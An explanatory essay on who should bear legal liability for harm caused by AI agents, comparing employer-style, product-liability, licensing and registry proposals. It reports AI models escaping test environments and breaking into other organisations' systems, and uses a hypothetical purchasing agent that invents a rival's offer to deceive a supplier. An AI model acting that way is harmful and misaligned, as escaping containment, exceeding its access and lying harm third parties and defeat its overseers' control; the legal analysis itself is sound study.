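OpenAI was testing the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems when they got out of a test environment that should have been sealed. After OpenAI's announcement, its competitor Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models reached the internet during tests and gained access to the systems of three other organisations.

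These cases involved no retailer or private user. Each laboratory was both developer and operator, because it had trained the models and was testing them for its own purposes. It could also stop the tests, as Anthropic did with all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of a problem.

The test environment of Anthropic's partner, Irregular, was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. If the law named the developer as operator, the organisations whose systems the models entered could claim against Anthropic without first working out which company had made the mistake, and Anthropic could take up the matter with Irregular afterwards. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is not an admission of legal liability.

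The incidents also show the limits of keeping records. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic did not discover it until late July, and the two affected organisations it managed to contact had noticed nothing. The company that holds the records also normally decides how much to publish. OpenAI released the findings of its internal investigation in August, on the same day as reports from two outside research firms, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, notes that the company still had not disclosed some details.

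The company is easy to identify in these cases, but it is less clear which law applies to it. A firm that tests driverless cars on public roads usually needs a permit because the tests put other road users at risk. A laboratory that tests a model in a supposedly sealed environment may look more like a private researcher until the model escapes.

The European Commission is considering this question under the EU's AI Act, which requires the developers of AI models to reduce certain risks. In October 2026 it sent both companies requests for information, asking among other things whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. In early December it was still assessing their replies. It could open formal proceedings that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's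 yearly sales.

However, the Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the inquiry, who said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption covered these incidents, a laboratory could face less scrutiny for an unreleased model running without its usual safeguards than for a finished product.

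An American court may also have to consider the issue. In September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants the court to prevent OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The group is in effect asking a judge to apply something close to a company-as-operator rule without a statute.

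### Which agents resemble driverless taxis

An agent is most like a driverless taxi when one firm builds, runs and monitors it. The laboratories' test agents meet that description, although the monitoring was poor. A refund agent that an airline built and ran itself would meet it too, and would also have a narrow task and a written policy to follow. A coding agent that a laboratory sells to the public and runs on its own servers comes fairly close, but its customers have more control over what it does than passengers have over a taxi.

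The retailer's purchasing agent is partly comparable to a driverless car. Every firm involved is identifiable, but a legislature would have to choose one or hold several responsible. An agent that runs an open-weight model on a private computer is a poor comparison, because only the user could act as its operator.

The same software can move between these groups. A start-up might host its agent for most customers but let a large retailer run a copy on the retailer's own servers, where the start-up cannot see or stop it. A rule for agents would therefore need a record of who was running the agent when the harm occurred, much as British law requires a way to tell which self-driving feature was on.

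## Proposals to name a responsible company for AI agents

No legislature appears to have passed a rule that treats a company as the operator of an AI agent, and few writers have proposed borrowing one from self-driving car law. Most proposals start instead from employment law, product liability or a register. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* found no court decision directly on point, although in related cases judges have focused on the person or company that designed, deployed or used the software rather than on the software itself.

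### Proposals that copy the British Act

Soder and colleagues, writing for interface, a European think tank, make the most detailed comparison with Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. They propose sorting AI agents into five levels of autonomy. At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and its user would be mainly responsible. Developers would begin to share responsibility at levels 3 and 4. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with little human involvement, so developers would bear most of the responsibility, and strict liability might be appropriate.

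"Developers" here includes the laboratory that trains the model and the firm that builds the agent around it. An injured person could often hold them jointly responsible without working out which one made the mistake. Insurers would pay the injured person first and then recover the money from the responsible firm, as in British car law.

The retailer's purchasing agent, which invented a rival's offer and cost a coat supplier £80,000, would probably be at level 4 or 5, because nobody read its messages before it sent them. The start-up that built it and the laboratory behind the model would therefore bear most of the loss. If the agent had needed an employee's approval for each message, the retailer would have kept more of the responsibility. Soder and colleagues expect this division of responsibility to encourage developers to build in approval steps.

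The British Act uses a single definition of self-driving rather than a scale of this kind, and Stamp points out in *A Model of Proactive Regulation for Autonomous Digital Systems* (2025) that avoiding the engineers' levels was deliberate. The parties to a dispute could argue about which of five levels an agent belonged to, and Soder and colleagues accept that researchers still lack a good way to measure autonomy.

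Because no authority approves AI agents the way British officials approve vehicles, Soder and colleagues want users to remain responsible for choosing an agent carefully and supervising it. Otherwise a business could reduce its own liability by giving its agent as much freedom as possible.

Helen Stamp, a legal researcher at the University of Western Australia, bases a general model for autonomous systems on the Act. Her model keeps the Act's authorised company, the user's immunity while the system is acting autonomously, and the clear handover that ends that immunity. An independent agency would investigate incidents. Stamp suggests surgical robots as one use, and says the model works best where one country's law applies and the parties are easy to identify.

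Stamp leaves out the Act's rules for vehicles with no user-in-charge, such as driverless taxis. Those rules may be more useful for AI agents, since nobody at the retailer was waiting to take over the negotiation. Handovers could still work for some tasks, because a purchasing agent can usually wait until an employee is free, while a car on a motorway can give its user only a few seconds' warning.

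Stamp applies the model to Uber's fatal crash in Arizona. She argues that under the model, prosecutors would have found it very difficult to charge the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, and Uber could have faced an aggravated offence if it had hidden safety flaws from the regulator. But her argument assumes that the car would have passed the British test for self-driving, even though Vasquez's job was to watch the road and intervene.

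The same problem could arise with AI agents. If developers weren't responsible for agents that had a human supervisor, a developer could require customers to approve every message, knowing that an employee with 500 messages a day would barely read them. A rule for agents would need to consider whether the supervisor had a realistic chance of catching the mistake.

*Embodied AI* (2025), a paper about robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, also recommends defining something like Britain's authorised self-driving entity. It leaves details unresolved, such as whether a robot's original manufacturer should remain responsible after someone installs a newer AI model on it.

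### Treating the deployer as an employer

A business could be liable for its AI agent's actions as it would be for an employee's. Vicarious liability currently requires a wrong by another legal person, so it does not cover AI agents, but courts or legislatures could extend it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) considers it plausible to extend the doctrine to agents that act for their designers or users. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one.

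If a human buyer had invented the £40 offer, the retailer would normally be liable, because negotiating prices was the buyer's job. Under an employer-style rule, the retailer would likewise owe the supplier £80,000 for the AI agent's lie, even if none of its managers had been careless. The supplier would not need to know who had written the software.

But employers are not liable for everything their staff do. If the agent had broken into the supplier's computers to find out what the coats cost to make, the retailer could argue that hacking was no part of the agent's job. Contract law has a similar limit. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an agent's order binds the deployer if the agent is acting within its scope, but the agent becomes harder to treat as the deployer's instrument as it chooses more of its own steps. When the instruction is just "get a good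 price", it is hard to say which actions fall outside it.

An employer-style rule would also settle who pays for any blame a jury places on the software. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study with mock jurors, explains that someone else has to absorb the AI's share of the fault. Suppose a jury found the purchasing agent itself 30% to blame. Without such a rule, either the companies would have to pay that £24,000 or the supplier would go without it. Under the rule, the deployer would pay all of it. The study adds that this might discourage companies from replacing staff with software, since doing so would no longer help them avoid liability.

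The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital technology regulator, IMDA, also concentrates on organisations that deploy agents, whether they build them or buy them. It says that humans must remain accountable and tells organisations to define responsibilities among their own staff and with outside suppliers. But it is a guide to good practice, not a liability rule, so it would not itself give the coat supplier a claim.

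The framework accepts that humans cannot continuously watch every agent. It recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and regularly checking that the approval is meaningful, for example by monitoring how often staff overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. A retailer following this advice might require a manager to approve the final £420,000 order, but that would not have exposed the lie if the manager saw the price without the negotiation.

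The main objection to deployer liability is its burden on small businesses. A café owner who uses an agent to order milk cannot inspect or correct the model, and has little power to negotiate with the company that sells it. Soder and colleagues say that, for this reason, deployers often bear an unfair share of the legal burden. But if the agent misleads a dairy, deployer liability places the loss on the café, which chose to use the agent and benefits from it, rather than on the dairy. Small businesses are already liable for their employees' mistakes and insure against them.

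Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI* describes how the cost could be spread by requiring deployers of certain high-risk systems to buy insurance or pay into a compensation fund. As in British car law, the insurer could then claim against the developer, which a small business such as a café could not afford to do. But until insurers have more data on agents' mistakes, they may charge small businesses high premiums or refuse to cover them.

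### Treating the developer as a manufacturer

If only deployers are liable, no one may have a financial reason to correct the agent. Suppose the start-up has 50 retail customers, and the agent's invented offers cost suppliers an average of £10,000 a year per retailer. The start-up could prevent nearly all of this loss by spending £200,000 a year on better checks. No single retailer would pay £200,000 to avoid £10,000 in liability. The retailers could jointly demand the change or move to another agent, but only if they noticed the problem. If the start-up were liable for the full £500,000, it would save almost £300,000 a year by adding the checks.

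Making only the start-up liable has the opposite weakness. Suppose each retailer could prevent half of its own suppliers' losses, or £5,000 of harm, by paying an employee £2,000 a year to check what the agent says about rival offers. This would be worth doing, but a retailer that never had to compensate suppliers would have no financial reason to do it. Soder and colleagues conclude that neither users nor developers should escape liability entirely.

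The AI LEAD Act, the main US federal bill on this subject, would put most liability on developers. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would apply product liability law to AI systems and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue. PolicyRisk lists four grounds for a claim: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was unreasonably dangerous when sold. A breach of a safety law would count as a defect, and in some incidents a court could infer a defect from what happened.

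According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill treats a deployer as a developer if the deployer substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the system. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* adds that a deployer can ask to leave the case if the developer is available and solvent. This gives the injured person some protection if the developer has no money.

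If the bill applied to the coat purchase, the supplier would mainly pursue the start-up. The retailer would probably not be liable if it had only set a target price. If the purchasing manager had told the agent to say whatever would get that price, the supplier could argue that the retailer had intentionally misused the agent. If the retailer had removed a check that stopped the agent from citing unverified offers, it might have substantially modified the product.

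The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

Existing product liability law would often not help the supplier, because it mainly covers injuries and damaged property. Even the EU's new Product Liability Directive does not cover a purely financial loss like the £80,000. A developer rule for AI agents would have to cover such losses, since many agents buy, sell and negotiate without handling physical objects.

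Developers might also avoid liability through their contracts. The start-up's terms could cap what it owes at one month's fees or waive the retailer's right to sue. The AI LEAD Act would make terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm from AI, including terms between a developer and a deployer. It is less clear what would happen if the retailer had promised to reimburse the start-up for any damages it had to pay. That promise would leave the supplier's rights intact but move the cost back to the retailer.

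Companies can reasonably object that they should be free to divide risks between themselves. A national retailer may be much better able to bear a loss than a start-up with ten employees. The law could let companies divide risks as long as the injured person can still recover in full from at least one of them. *Governing AI Agents* quotes a similar principle from OpenAI researchers, that at least one human entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an AI agent causes.

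*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a more limited duty for developers, called the "Reasonable Agent" standard. A court would look for features such as a request for confirmation before an important action and records that nobody can secretly alter. If the start-up gave the retailer a useful way to review messages, and the retailer knowingly switched to autonomous mode, the records would show that the retailer had chosen to relax its control. A single permission screen at the start would not be enough for agents that run for months.

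A judge could check for these features without understanding how the model works, but an agent could have all of them and still lie. Judges would also need to apply the standard carefully to private users, such as the woman whose agent lied to the seller of a second-hand sofa. Clicking "allow all" on a screen she barely read is weak evidence that she knowingly accepted the risk.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, in a case that tests what a developer owes the public under existing law. The suit followed several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models, including the Hugging Face breach. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and made misleading statements about safety. OpenAI was running the models itself in the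 Hugging Face case, so a ruling may not settle how to divide responsibility between a developer and its business customers.

### Requiring permission first

A licensing rule would identify the responsible company before any harm occurred. Soder and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring authorisation for the most autonomous agents in certain high-risk settings. A licence might be reasonable for agents that prescribe medicines or move customers' savings, but it would be excessive for every agent that buys coats. The rule could require applicants to show test results, adequate insurance and the ability to stop the agent quickly. Someone running an open-weight model at home would struggle to meet those conditions and have to keep the agent out of licensed fields.

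Licensing may favour large firms. An application that costs £500,000 is a minor expense for a leading laboratory but could ruin a start-up. Large firms also have more staff to send to consultations on the rules, and they may persuade the regulator to adopt standards that suit them.

Stamp makes nearly the opposite argument. She thinks companies are more likely to gain influence over regulators when there are no rules in advance, because regulators then depend on the company to explain its own technology after an accident. She believes this happened in Arizona after the Uber crash. A company that cannot sell its product until it supplies the safety information has a strong commercial reason to do so. She does not claim that such a rule would eliminate companies' influence.

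The British Act gives some reason for caution. During the consultation, Waymo wanted regulators to let each developer choose and document its own safety methods, and another company thought regulators should not dictate what a safety case contained. The Law Commissions nevertheless recommended that the regulator set the level of safety. They also recommended specialist independent investigators, but Stamp says the Act weakened this proposal by creating inspectors whose terms the transport secretary decides.

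Stamp's argument deals better with regulators' lack of information than with the cost of applying. A legislature could reduce that cost by adjusting the requirements to the size of the business, as the British government proposes to do with its financial test for self-driving entities. It could also exempt agents that can spend only small amounts, as long as the limit applied to the combined spending of all of an owner's agents.

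### Linking each agent to a legal person

A register can identify who is behind an agent without certifying that the agent is safe. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a system of digital identities and argues that without one, people must either confirm each step an agent takes, which makes the agent little more than a tool, or accept the risk of abuses such as fraud with cloned voices. Hoel and Aguirre also want a register of AI systems.

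The most elaborate plan is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, from Blycha and colleagues. They point out that existing technical systems can confirm that an agent exists and has permission to use a service, but cannot identify who is legally responsible for it. They would enter each agent in an independent legal registry and link it to at least one identified legal person. Machine-readable legal documents would set out what the agent may do, and software would check the agent's actions against them in real time. An agent whose ownership was unclear could not be registered, and businesses would be encouraged to deal only with registered agents.

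Under this plan, the coat supplier's computer could look up the purchasing agent before negotiating and find the retailer's name. The agent's legal documents might forbid it to mention any rival offer not in the retailer's files. The register would not by itself determine how the retailer, the start-up and the laboratory should share the loss, but the supplier would have someone to sue.

The plan depends on people being able to recognise an agent. If a fraudster's agent passes for a human buyer, the supplier may never consult the register. A fraudster could also pay someone with no assets to register the agent. The limits Blycha and colleagues list include participants outside the system and the lack of empirical testing.

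They consider it an open question whether the person who deploys an agent should be strictly liable for the harm it causes. They think strict liability could discourage businesses from using agents at all if there is no practical way to manage and insure the risk. But if the harm is too large to insure, that may be a good reason not to deploy the agent yet.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) considers agents that could do business through a blockchain with little human control. It describes three ways to pay for the harm they cause: a human sponsor could be fully liable, the agent could carry compulsory insurance, or the agent could lock up cryptocurrency as security. The paper recommends starting with sponsors and moving gradually to insurance and security deposits. It lists as a disadvantage that sponsors would control their agents tightly to limit their own liability, but this control would benefit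 anyone the agents might harm.

A deposit protects people only up to its value. If the purchasing agent had locked up £20,000, the supplier would still lose £60,000. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that Roman law had a similar limit for slaves who ran businesses. A creditor could claim the whole debt if the master had ordered the deal, but otherwise could often claim only up to the value of the fund the slave managed. Creditors could at least identify the master, which may not be possible with an AI agent's creator.

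A compensation fund could cover the remaining cases. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, funded by motor insurers, already compensates people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers. Under a similar fund for AI agents, responsible companies would pay for harm caused by agents they had nothing to do with, which would give them a financial reason to help detect unregistered agents and keep them off their services.

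The designs give different answers when the circumstances of the purchase change.

| Design | Retailer's agent buys coats | Private user's agent buys a sofa | User runs an open-weight model at home | Nobody can trace the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer as employer | The retailer pays | The user pays, if the rule covers private individuals | The user pays, if the rule covers private individuals | Nobody pays |
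| Developer as manufacturer | The start-up pays, and perhaps the laboratory | The start-up pays, and perhaps the laboratory | The laboratory might pay, if its model was defective | The laboratory might pay, if anyone can identify the model |
| Licensed company | The licence holder pays | The licence holder pays | The user would be breaking the law in a licensed field | Nobody pays, unless there is a fund |
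| Registered agent | The register identifies the retailer | The register identifies the user or the start-up | The register identifies the user, who may have no money | The seller could have refused to deal with an unregistered agent |

### Duties and evidence without personhood

None of these proposals requires software to be a legal person. The legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay separate an AI's legal status from who is responsible for what it does. They conclude that attributing responsibility "can operate without status", as quoted by the law firm Jones Walker. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl likewise argue that AI agents do not need personhood. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) would allow limited legal recognition of AI in particular settings but keep humans ultimately liable.

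*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes giving AI agents legal duties without rights. Developers would have to design agents that act within the law when serving their users and refuse unlawful instructions. O'Keefe and his colleagues fear that agents would otherwise be "AI henchmen" that do whatever their users want. Their proposal combines approval of an agent's design before release with sanctions afterwards.

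A law-following purchasing agent would not have invented the £40 offer. It could still have kept the retailer's maximum price secret, as an honest human buyer may. If it lied anyway, its breach of duty would not in itself get the supplier any money, so the law would still need to make a company pay. But the duty could help with vicarious liability, because if the law recognised the agent's lie as a wrong, a court could hold the retailer liable for it as an employer.

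*The Law-Following AI Framework* objects that developers cannot simply program the law into modern AI systems, because these systems learn their behaviour and do not follow a fixed set of written rules. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises another problem: some conduct is harmless when humans do it but harmful at an AI's speed and scale. For example, a human buyer may lawfully ask ten suppliers for quotes and choose none of them. An agent that did this to 50,000 suppliers every hour could overwhelm them without breaking any rule written for humans.

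Mukherjee and Chang would use an AI's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction, and the developer can say that the product has many lawful uses, so neither may be liable under current rules.

In such a case, Mukherjee and Chang would have the court treat how the agent pursued its goal as indirect evidence of intent, what it predicted as evidence of foresight, and its safety features as evidence of how much care people had taken. The court would then map the links between the humans, companies and AI systems involved, and divide responsibility among the humans and companies.

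In the coat case, the records might show that the agent tried honest arguments first and invented offers only when those failed. They might also show that the agent predicted the supplier would lower its price if it believed a rival was cheaper, and that no safeguard compared the agent's claims with the retailer's files. This evidence would support holding the start-up responsible if it had trained the agent to get low prices and never tested its honesty, or the retailer if it had switched off a safeguard.

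This method could make it easier to prove fault that the agent's independence would otherwise hide. But an agent may appear to intend something that no person or company intended. The lying might have emerged from training in a way that neither the start-up nor the laboratory chose or could reasonably have detected. The evidence would then show how the supplier lost £80,000 without showing that any person or company was at fault, so the supplier could recover the money only under a rule that does not require fault.
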